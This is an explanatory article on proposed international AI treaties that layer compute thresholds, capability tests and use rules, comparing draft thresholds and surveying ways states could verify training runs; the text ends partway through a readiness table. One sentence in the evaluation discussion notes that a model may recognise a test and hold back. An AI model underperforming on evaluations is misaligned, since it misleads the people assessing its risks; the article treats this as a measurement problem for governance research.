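# Layered AI treaties that combine compute limits, capability tests and rules on use

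## What a layered AI agreement is

A layered AI agreement is a proposed treaty that combines three sets of obligations on states about artificial intelligence. The amount of computing used to train an AI model determines which projects the authorities examine. Whether the model may go ahead then depends on tests of what it can do. Rules on use limit what people may do with the model, and each state enforces these rules under its own law.

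As of December 2026, no treaty of this kind exists, though there are drafts and a technical literature on whether states could check on one another. One draft, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would have a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, published after the November 2026 US elections, still treats an AI treaty with China as something Washington might one day want. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports only an agreement to keep talking and a proposal that the two countries notify each other of dangerous AI incidents.

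### How developers train a model, and how to count the work

The drafts are mostly about frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Such a model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which a computer combines with an input, such as text, to produce an output. The parameters start out random. Training software gives the model a stretch of text and has it predict the next token, which is a fragment of a word. The software then compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and by rewarding success at tasks such as programming.

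Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition. One such arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and the total number that went into a model is its training compute. A rule of thumb for the main stage of training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Each parameter costs about two operations when the model makes its guess and about four more when the software works out the corrections. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

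An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do roughly 10^15 operations a second in a number format typical of training, and in practice perhaps 40% of that. This run would take one chip about 4,750 years, or 20,000 chips about three months. Ordinary processors would take even longer, because they are not built to do huge blocks of multiplications in parallel. The model is also too big for one chip's memory. Half a trillion parameters fill about a terabyte and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the chips have to split the model between them and constantly exchange results over very fast links. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) accordingly counts AI work as large-scale when it occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months.

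A compute threshold is an amount of computing above which a duty or a ban applies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that drafters can write it as a total (FLOP) or as a speed (FLOP/s). A total applies to a training run however long it takes, while a speed applies to a facility whatever it is running. A thousand H100s could finish the run above in a little under five years. A speed limit set above the combined speed of those chips would miss that run, but a limit on the total would cover it if someone had tracked the computing used.

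### Why one kind of rule is not enough

Computing power appeals to treaty designers because it depends on physical hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists five properties that make it suited to verification: frontier training requires it, large amounts of it are easy to detect, states can withhold it (chips can't be copied like data or an algorithm), inspectors can measure it, and few companies have it. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

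The compute used to train a model is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. Two developers can use the same 6 × 10^25 FLOP, one to train a fairly harmless model and the other to train one that helps people design pathogens. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the compute needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time, which would let more actors break an agreement and make the rules harder to enforce. Baker and colleagues also point out that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes.

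A model's capabilities are closer to what a treaty is meant to prevent, but they are much harder to measure. Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to examine. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, but the two carried different warhead configurations, which gave inspectors a physical difference to check. The paper finds no equivalent measurement for AI that experts everywhere would accept as showing in advance that a system will do harm.

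Testers instead give the model tasks and score the results. A low score can mean that the model is weak, that the testers did too little elicitation (work to draw out its best performance), or that the model recognised the test and held back. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* covers tests of behaviour rather than ability, but some of the difficulties it describes apply to both. All tests are proxies, because nobody can put a model in every possible situation, and more capable models are better at recognising an artificial one. Even so, models that did better in the tests in OpenAI's study tended to do better in real use.

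Rules on use cover harmful uses such as fraud, covert propaganda or help with a weapon. These are what people actually fear, but they leave a foreign inspector almost nothing to find. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, observes that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Inspecting public products does not help much either, since a state or company running a disinformation operation has no reason to offer the AI it uses to the public.

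In 1963 the nuclear powers negotiated over a complete test ban but settled on a treaty that left out underground explosions. According to an article in War on the Rocks, these were the category that required intrusive verification. A layered AI agreement also has a category that is hard to verify, the rules on use, but it keeps them in the treaty and leaves their enforcement to national law.

### One imaginary model, followed through

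The compute layer consists of the obligations that depend on how much computing someone holds or uses, and the checks on compliance with them. The evaluation layer consists of the obligations that depend on test results. The use layer consists of the obligations on what AI systems may be used for. States enforce these use obligations mainly at home.

Suppose a company in state A plans a training run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the treaty's threshold is 10^25 (an arbitrary figure). The treaty covers the project because of its size alone, before anyone has decided whether the model is dangerous. The company declares the run before training starts, perhaps to a national authority, the domestic body that carries out the treaty's duties. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes such a system, in which the firm that supplies the computing confirms the notification before giving the developer access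 to its machines. The authority then has a second party with records of the run.

Once training is finished, or at agreed points during it, testers run the standard tests. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires every frontier model to be tested for how far it would widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and bars large-scale release until the developer has dealt with any unmanageable risk. If the model fails because it gives a beginner real help with a pathogen, the company adds safeguards and the testers try again. The authority approves release once the result is acceptable. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a forum post with example rules, would require approval even for models that a company uses only internally. That seems sensible, since a developer can do a lot with a model it never releases.

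The same post also proposes a list of uses that would remain banned after a model is approved, among them covert influence campaigns, fraud, and help for unapproved users in fields such as chemical and biological weapons. If a customer in state A uses the model for fraud, A's police and courts handle the case. State B may learn of it from A's reports or from the newspapers, or not at all. B could see the data centre from orbit and could perhaps send an observer to the tests, but it has much less evidence about how the model is used and depends largely on A's word.

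A model trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP would not have to be declared or tested, however capable it was, and only the use layer would apply to it.

Work on verification outside the treaty drafts uses similar divisions. *Summary* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, lists what states would need to know about each other: where the AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting AIs can do. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sorts checks on exported chips by location, user and use.

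### Verification and enforcement

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. A state can do some of this alone, using satellites, signals intelligence and other remote methods, which are called national technical means in nuclear arms control. Harack and colleagues think these methods can show the broad outline of a rival's activity, such as its investment in chips and power supply, but cannot reliably show which computations the chips perform. Checking the computations requires the inspected state to cooperate by trying to demonstrate its compliance to a verifier who may well doubt it. The evidence that would satisfy the verifier may also expose commercial or military secrets.

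Enforcement is the response to apparent violations found through verification. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear non-proliferation, where the two tasks are divided. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent violations to states, chiefly through the UN Security Council, and the states decide how to respond. An agreement can also make refusal to cooperate a violation itself, so that a state gains little by refusing. Some technology would combine verification and enforcement. For example, a chip that blocks forbidden workloads both demonstrates compliance and compels it.

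In the use layer, state A enforces the rule against its own citizens, and state B has to verify that enforcement. B must judge whether A's institutions investigate and prosecute violations, a question that sensors cannot settle.

### From a goal to a claim that someone can check

Most governments could sign on to the goal of "no dangerous models", but none could verify it as it stands, because it does not specify which models count, what makes one dangerous, or who decides. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues), a joint US-Chinese paper that the Safe AI Forum published in November 2026, examines how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims".

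For the imaginary treaty, a claim might read: no developer in state A has released a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP that scores above an agreed level on an agreed test. This is already much narrower than the goal. It is also still several claims in one, and the framework of Baker and colleagues shows how to take it apart. State B would have to confirm that

- the models A declared were trained in the way A described;
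- their test results are genuine;
- A's known data centres did no large-scale work beyond what A declared;
- A has no hidden data centres, and no large scattered collections of chips, that could do such work.

The last two are claims that something does not exist, which are always hard to prove. A can show B a compliant data centre, but it cannot show B that no other data centre exists.

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to checking claims, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. These correspond fairly well to methods that other authors describe. One small claim that might be checked is that the model a company now offers its customers is the same one that passed the tests.

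Oversight would rely on people. Auditors could watch the tests and check the company's records, and employees with legal protection could report a swap. The UN Scientific Advisory Board includes both audits and whistleblower protection among its options. Little of this needs new technology, but it requires access and some trust in the auditors.

The company could use cryptography to prove that its service runs the tested model. It could publish a digital fingerprint of that model, a short code that changes if any parameter changes, and later prove that the model in service has the same fingerprint. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, explains the general principle that one party can run an agreed program on its private data and the other can be certain that the result is valid without seeing the data. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar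 case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, and adds that well-designed systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, this kind of checking already works at limited scale for computations that are not very sensitive, but the most sensitive ones would first require serious investment in data-centre security.

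Verification through infrastructure would build the checks into hardware and buildings. The UN brief mentions tamper-detecting power meters, monitors on the links between chips, and neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together. For mechanisms that rival states could rely on, the brief reports expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to outright impossibility. This approach overlaps with proof, since some of the cryptographic methods depend on security features inside the chip.

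Shih and colleagues themselves caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity. Harack and colleagues write that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even then. Baker and colleagues stress that even if a verifier establishes beyond doubt that a model stayed under a compute limit or below a test score, somebody must still show that the limit or score is related to the danger.

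### Two meanings of "layered"

The literature uses the word "layer" in two ways. In a layered agreement, the layers are different obligations: to declare the training run, pass the tests and obey the limits on use. Baker and colleagues instead use the word for six largely independent ways of checking the same rules. These are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors that record things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies.

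Layers of verification are supposed to duplicate one another. Each of the six, fully built, could verify compliance by itself, so if state A defeats the power sensors, a whistleblower may still expose the undeclared run. Layers of obligation don't automatically back each other up. If state A conceals the run altogether, the testers never receive the model, so even good tests can't make up for the missing declaration. An agreement can have either kind of layering without the other. It might use six checks to verify a single compute threshold, or impose all three obligations with only one weak check on each.

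## The main proposals and where their thresholds lie

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) contains one of the earliest complete treaty texts on AI, with two compute thresholds. Above the Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP, states would forbid anyone to develop, possess or use an AI system. Between the Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold, developers and users would have to show that they followed suitable safeguards, such as information security, probabilistic risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits. Another clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in most or all fields, regardless of compute.

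The upper figure, 10^24 FLOP, was soon out of date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than that by mid-2025. Developers had published the parameters of many of them, so a government applying the 2023 wording would have to stop people from using files already on their own computers. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, think that is infeasible. Their agreement keeps the 10^24 figure but applies it to new training runs, and it sets a smaller limit on further training of existing models.

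Other drafts set a different ceiling or none at all. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and Newport, 2024) bans training runs only above 10^27 FLOP and requires licences for large runs below that. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets the same ceiling. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap, Thorsteinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a system of controls on chips, clusters and supply chains that could stop any training run above an agreed size. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which allows large runs but has public testers examine the model as it develops and requires states to halt the work if the testers find the risk unacceptable.

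### The figures side by side

The table gives the thresholds that Koopmanschap and Barten compiled for four of these drafts, and adds those of the 2023 treaty and the conditional treaty. Activities above a strict threshold are illegal, and those above a regulated threshold need approval, a licence or monitoring. Post-training is further training after the main stage. Compute totals are in FLOP.

| Draft | Strict: training run | Strict: post-training | Strict: speed | Regulated: training run | Regulated: speed |
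|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^24 | none | none | 10^21 | none |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | none | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | none | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 | 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none | none | none | none |
| Scholefield and colleagues | none | none | none | testers choose the figure | none |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^23 | none | 10^22 | 16 H100-equivalents (about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s) |

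The numbers for Aguirre and for the MIRI agreement match the wording of the drafts, but the labels need some care. Aguirre's list of provisions attaches a duty to report to the 10^25 line. Koopmanschap and Barten treat that line as the start of a licensing regime, and they also credit his proposal with approval before training and with licences for developers or users. With MIRI the label is too mild. They call the band above 10^22 FLOP a monitoring regime, yet nobody could start a run in it without written consent from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically at the site. (Koopmanschap is also a co-author of the pause-button paper, and Barten of the conditional treaty, so this is a comparison by participants.)

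*A Narrow Path* requires developers to get a licence for any post-training that makes a finished model more capable, regardless of how much compute it uses.

The drafts also differ in what they count. Miotti and Wasil count operations on 32-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues count the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, so a developer can't shrink the total by switching to a coarser number format. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* has the widest count. Its ceiling of 10^27 FLOP covers all the computing behind a model's output, including the computing used to run the model. It also covers the computing behind any AI-generated material that went into the model, traced back through earlier models until a person made a significant change. Suppose a company spends 6 × 10^26 FLOP training a model on text from another model that itself took 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Each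 training run is below the ceiling, but the total is at least 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, which exceeds it. Aguirre's ceiling is therefore tighter than a limit of 10^27 FLOP on training compute alone.

Scholefield and colleagues observe that treaty proposals usually set lower thresholds than domestic law. The EU's AI Act puts general-purpose models in its "systemic risk" category above 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order under President Biden required reports above 10^26. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre are exceptions because their regulated threshold equals the EU's.

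### One training run under each draft

A run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, half the size of the imaginary project in state A, would be illegal under the pause-button proposal because it is three times the limit. It is thirty times the limit in the MIRI agreement and would be illegal there too, unless the agreement's technical body granted an exception, which it can do for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. The 2023 treaty would also forbid it.

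Under *A Narrow Path*, the same run needs a licence because it is above 10^25 and well below 10^27. Aguirre would require the developer to report the run and, on Koopmanschap and Barten's reading, to get a licence. Under the conditional treaty, the requirements depend on a threshold that nobody has chosen yet. If the testers adopted the EU's 10^25, the developer could start the run but would have to accept audits during it.

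The developer would have to comply with the speed limits as well as the limit on total compute. If the strict limit of 10^19 FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path* applies to a facility's peak performance, it allows about 10,000 H100s. At 40% of their peak, those chips would finish the example run in about 87 days, so the speed limit would not prevent it. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take them nearly eight years, so the speed limit would constrain the very largest projects long before the total limit did. Aguirre's figure of 10^20 FLOP/s instead limits the rate of computing behind a model's outputs, i.e. how fast the AI may operate.

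MIRI uses its hardware limit to make the training limits hard to break in secret. Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or memory has to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of them, running at half their peak in a fast 8-bit format, would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Small unmonitored clusters could therefore pass the regulated threshold but would struggle to reach the banned level. The post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP is easier to break in secret, since a patient violator with 16 chips could reach it in about 73 days on the same assumptions.

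### Who decides, and what states have to do

The 2023 treaty leaves nearly everything to national governments. Each state would enforce the ban with its own institutions, declare its large concentrations of hardware and regulate the band between the two thresholds. The parties would meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the thresholds. They promise only to negotiate in good faith over creating an international agency, which could eventually lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. States could also add their own rules, based, for example, on test scores or the fields in which people use a system.

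Aguirre also expects the jurisdictions that host AI systems to impose the ceilings, but says prohibitions need international agreement because a developer can generally avoid a local ban by moving. Koopmanschap and Barten list no approval of individual runs in the pause button proposal, only controls that keep every run below the cap.

The MIRI agreement is far more centralised. Its Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China, acting by consensus, and either could veto a decision of the Coalition Technical Body, which would run the system day to day. The head of that body could change a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval. Other states would pass the necessary laws and locate and declare their chips, but they would have little say over training. For example, a French company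 planning a training run 200 times smaller than that of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, would need consent from both American and Chinese inspectors.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposed a body more like a UN agency. Its 15-member council had seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. If the agency did not respond to a declared run within 30 days, the run was automatically approved, unless the agency had extended the deadline. The November 2025 text drops both features. It probably reflects more accurately who holds power in AI, but it gives everyone else less reason to see the rules as their own.

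The conditional treaty relies on AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. They would set and revise the threshold and judge each model above it. The paper's summary gives the institutes authority to pause development, but the detailed provisions have them judge the models and leave states to carry out the pause. The treaty would cover private and public developers, both civilian and military. It would need both the United States and China, but at the time of the paper China had no official national institute, only five organisations that together did similar work. Scholefield and colleagues add that an institute may get the deepest access only to models from its own country. Each country would then have its own body judge its models, and China and the United States would have to accept each other's findings.

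### Why MIRI would restrict research

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years (3^4.2 ≈ 100), a run of 10^22 FLOP, which takes 16 H100s one week, would produce what now takes 10^24 FLOP. A regulator who wanted to hold capabilities constant would have to keep lowering the thresholds, eventually to the level of consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues don't think anyone should monitor even if it were possible.

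Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years' progress at the usual pace. A different approach to AI might need few specialised chips, and the whole system of thresholds would then miss it.

Their agreement therefore restricts research as well as training. The restrictions cover

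- methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways of spreading training over many scattered sites, or of getting round the compute thresholds;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would sort this work into controlled research, which may continue under monitoring, and prohibited research, which states may not fund, host, teach or publish. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. Each state would need an agency to explain the rules to researchers and impose penalties. The United States and China would also interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations.

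Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and "normally a bad idea", but they think the restrictions could work because few people are involved, with perhaps 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies. They concede that a handful of researchers pursuing another approach on ordinary hardware might escape notice. This seems to be the weakest point of the design, since the restrictions are meant to stop small groups with better methods.

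The conditional treaty's provisions do not limit research. Research progress would let more capable models fall below the treaty's compute threshold and avoid the audits. To address this, it lets the institutes revise the threshold and add measures other than compute.

### Which drafts are layered

The conditional treaty is the clearest example of a compute layer combined with an evaluation layer. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both allow developers to obtain permission within a range of compute, but set a cap above that range that no test result can lift. The 2023 treaty has the same structure with much lower thresholds, and is vaguer about what a developer must show to get permission.

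The "pause button" proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues is mainly a cap on compute. It targets the hardware that makes AI at a dangerous scale possible, and they contrast it with proposals that focus only on evaluating models or on oversight after the fact.

MIRI's agreement is also mainly a cap, but it includes an element of the evaluation layer. In the band between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer submits its code, data and an estimate of the compute, and inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Permission at that stage depends on how the developer will train the model, because there is no model to test yet. If monitoring later shows worrying capabilities or behaviour, the technical body can order a pause. A separate article provides for evaluations of models in this band, mainly to keep the thresholds up to date.

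The proposals contain few rules on use. Scholefield and colleagues treat malicious use as one of the risks that could lead an institute to refuse a model, but they do not list forbidden uses. The MIRI agreement concentrates on stopping new and larger models and would let people keep using existing chatbots. In August 2025 its drafters thought that running existing models did not obviously bring anyone much closer to superintelligence. They also warned that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, the longer capabilities advanced before an agreement took effect.

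### A cap or a conditional permit

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. Once a dangerous model exists, authorities have to control how people run it as well as how developers train it, which takes much more intrusive monitoring. PauseAI, a campaign group, included expected capabilities in its proposed threshold, but conceded that they are hard to predict and that this part of the threshold might be hard to enforce.

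They also doubt that anyone is competent to issue the permit. In their view, no one knows how to make advanced AI reliably follow human values, so regulators and international standards bodies would be certifying something they cannot judge. If a mistake could mean human extinction, they argue, the limit should be low enough to leave a safety margin. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives two further reasons for a low limit: current models are already strong, and algorithms will improve before any agreement takes effect. The drafters accept that a low limit means giving up some useful AI. They compare this with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

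Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the tests their treaty depends on are weak. They describe evaluation as an immature science, in which rewording a prompt can noticeably change a score, and they cite the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They still rely on tests, partly because the link between training compute and capability is only an observed pattern. They therefore use compute as an "initial filter" and examine the model itself before stopping anyone.

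Another reason is that the British and American institutes have already jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so part of the system exists, and requirements can tighten as the methods improve. Under the treaty, accredited auditors would also examine the developer's security and management, and the institutes could demand a safety case, a structured argument that risks stay below a set level. The US nuclear regulator, for example, aims to keep the frequency of reactor core damage below one in 10,000 per year. AI has no comparable figure yet, nor an agreed way to calculate one.

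The audits would take place during development, at intervals the institutes approve, so a developer would not finish a huge training run before anyone tested the model. This answers only part of MIRI's objection about timing, because any dangerous ability the testers found would be in a model that already exists.

The researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that cannot do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology falls far short of helping a novice build a weapon. This favours conditional permission, provided the elicitation was good enough to make a low score meaningful.

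Much depends on what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Under a cap, a run above the limit is illegal whatever the tests might have shown. The conditional treaty is ambiguous. One provision has the institutes satisfy themselves that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, and the next requires a pause if they determine that it does. If the testers can establish neither, the developer does not yet have permission to continue under the first provision, but nobody has grounds to stop it under the second. Scholefield and colleagues describe the tests as immature, so many models could end up in that position, and the treaty would be much stricter if its final text made a pause the default.

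## The compute layer: counting and checking large training runs

Someone has to establish how much computing each training run used, whether a treaty caps runs or lets testers decide about them. Suppose state A declares the imaginary run described earlier, of 6 × 10^25 FLOP on 20,000 H100s over about three months. State B will want to know whether the FLOP figure is right, whether the chips did that work and nothing else, and whether A has other, undeclared chips.

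### Two ways to count a run

The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D estimates compute from the model's design, so B can apply it as soon as A declares the numbers of parameters and tokens. It assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many developers now build "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these, N must be the number used per token. If the imaginary model used a tenth of its 500 billion parameters for each token, its training would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the imaginary treaty's threshold of 10^25. B therefore also needs to know how many parameters the model uses per token.

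The other count works from the hardware:

C ≈ number of chips × useful FLOP/s per chip × seconds

At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 20,000 of them would take 87 days to reach 6 × 10^25 operations.

The two totals should agree, but A could cheat by declaring a lower utilisation than it achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and how much depends on the skill of the engineers. If A declares 40% but achieves 50%, the difference over 87 days comes to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a second run above the threshold. Baker and colleagues list this among the open technical problems. Given a workload and a description of the cluster (the group of linked chips), a verifier needs to estimate the best utilisation the operator could achieve and the power the chips should draw at that level.

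Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) describes an innocent reason why the compute a developer declares might be lower than the compute its chips performed. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later. A developer could then honestly declare a run of 10^25 FLOP although its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A dishonest developer could give the same explanation but use the extra 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the largest run the MIRI agreement allows, for a different model.

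### What the developer declares

Baker and colleagues would have companies declare the large clusters they own and what they use them for. The list of clusters is less sensitive, since even the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A declaration of use would include the model's parameters, the training data, the code and information about how heavily the chips were used, which is nearly everything an AI company wants to keep secret. The company would therefore submit this material through technology that lets the verifier run agreed tests on it without seeing it.

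The core of the declaration for a training run is what Scher and Thiergart call a training transcript. It contains everything needed to repeat the run: the data, the settings, the random seed (the number the software uses to generate the random starting parameters) and checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. Keeping these records requires no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think a registry could be working in under a year.

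A developer could try to get round a threshold by declaring one large run as several small ones, each continuing where the last stopped. To prevent this, Scher and Thiergart suggest that training should start from parameters the verifier can regenerate from the declared seed. If a run secretly continued an earlier one, its starting parameters would not match. Post-training legitimately starts from a finished model, so its declaration would have to identify the original run and give the combined compute of both.

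State A could also split unreported work between a declared data centre and a hidden one, staying just below the threshold in each. As a safety margin, Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier look for violations half the size of the one it wants to rule out.

### Balancing the accounts

In compute accounting, B uses records of chip ownership to calculate how much computing A's declared sites could have done. Inspectors can compare these records with the chips on site. B then subtracts the uses it has verified and checks whether enough unexplained chip time remains for a prohibited run.

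The accounting has to be very accurate. A site with 100,000 H100s can do about 1.3 × 10^27 useful FLOP in a year. If B can account for 99% of that, the missing 1% is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a training run above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, B would have to account for all but about 0.08% of the site's compute. Baker and colleagues point out that verification often relies on samples and approximations, which makes small violations hard to tell from statistical noise. This is one reason they cover only large-scale work.

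Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about declared sites. They argue that a lower threshold does not by itself weaken the controls there, because inspectors and devices monitor each chip individually. That seems right for a system that can identify or block the work on every chip, but less convincing for one that compares totals, because a 1% error can hide more computing at a larger site.

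### Checking that the chips did the declared work

Training a model and running one use the same basic arithmetic, so B can't tell them apart by looking at individual operations. B needs a way to connect the chips' activity with A's declaration.

In **partial re-running**, the verifier picks a few intervals of the declared run at random, loads the checkpoint from the start of each, and repeats the training steps to check that they produce the next checkpoint. Suppose A saved a checkpoint every hour for 87 days, which makes about 2,080 intervals, but invented the records for 5% of them while its chips did other work. If B re-runs 60 intervals, or about 3% of the run, the chance that it picks none of the invented ones is 0.95^60, or about 5%. B therefore has about a 95% chance of catching A. With 1,000 chips of its own, B would need about 50 days.

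The calculation assumes that invented records fail the test. Scher and Thiergart are unsure how well the method would work against a determined cheater, and say it may be impossible to prove that the declared transcript is the only one that leads to the final model. Baker and colleagues' list of remaining work also includes tests for code and data designed to fool the check.

B also needs somewhere to re-run A's secret code. Harack and colleagues would use a jointly guarded neutral data centre, like those the UN brief mentions. Equipment in A's own data centre would record fingerprints of the data during training. A would later bring the encrypted data to the neutral site, and the fingerprints would show that it was the same data. B would bring its tests, which can stay secret too, and only the results would leave the building. The chips are a problem because they come from a long chain of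 suppliers, and either state may suspect that a supplier has built in a back door. Scher and Thiergart think strict physical security, with resident staff who have little outside contact, might make up for imperfect chips.

**Security features inside the chips.** Some AI chips already have secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could keep a signed log of what the chip does. Some chips also support confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither reveals to the other. According to Baker and colleagues, Nvidia, Huawei, Graphcore and Google have built or announced versions of it, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used some of these versions in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

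They expect that attackers could break the current versions. Manufacturers did not design them to withstand a state that owns the chip and can spend years attacking it in a laboratory. If such a state extracted the chip's secret key, it could sign false logs. Designing better chips would take years, and replacing the existing ones would take longer. Harack and colleagues add that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished cutting-edge chip without destroying it. China would have to trust Nvidia's designs and the United States would have to trust Huawei's, or the two countries would need a way to make chips together.

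A network tap on the cables between chips can record the results they exchange during training, or a fingerprint of those results, to compare with the declared work. The taps do not need the most advanced manufacturing, so both states could inspect the designs or build the devices jointly. Harack and colleagues think this general kind of equipment might take as little as several months to design, build and install, but they leave open how difficult and expensive the complete scheme would be at scale.

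Scher and Thiergart describe a more elaborate device, a secure processor that sits next to the AI chip inside a sealed box and can monitor or restrict the chip's work. Opening the box would destroy the chip. They estimate that development would take one to two years, and mass production and installation another year.

**Power and other sensors.** Training makes many chips start and stop together. When Meta trained Llama 3.1, the data centre's power use jumped by tens of megawatts at a time. An operator could hide these jumps by starting servers gradually, or could make training resemble ordinary use of a finished model, which would slow it by perhaps 20%. Scher and Thiergart propose giving an inspector temporary access to the code to confirm that the chips are doing permitted work while sensors record the pattern of power use. Later inspections would need only the sensors, unless the pattern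 changed.

A treaty could limit the connections between chips. An operator would arrange chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections can carry text to and from users, but not the much larger corrections that groups have to exchange while training a model together. Inspectors and cameras can check the cables without anyone reading the operator's code. They only need to confirm that the groups can't work together, so discrepancies from recomputation don't matter. The limits might also stop legitimate work with images or video, and better methods of training over slow connections could defeat them.

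A single group of 128 chips can still train a model by itself. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s per chip, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 226 days and 10^25 FLOP in a little over six years. The method therefore suits a cap of 10^25 FLOP much better than MIRI's cap of 10^24.

**Inspectors.** This technology is meant to let A avoid showing its code to foreigners. If A agreed to show it, inspectors could read what the chips were running. Scher and Thiergart say that more access can replace technology that isn't ready. If doubts remain, the chips can be switched off, and inspectors can confirm this fairly easily from the power supply. Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutdown as the last resort that makes control of declared sites reliable, though a state that depends on those chips for its hospitals or army would be very reluctant to use it.

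### How ready the methods are

The estimates in the last column are Scher and Thiergart's, and cover both design and installation.

| Check | What exists | What is missing | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of training transcripts | Ordinary record-keeping | A duty to keep the records | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors who read code | Qualified people | Permission to see it | 1–2 years |
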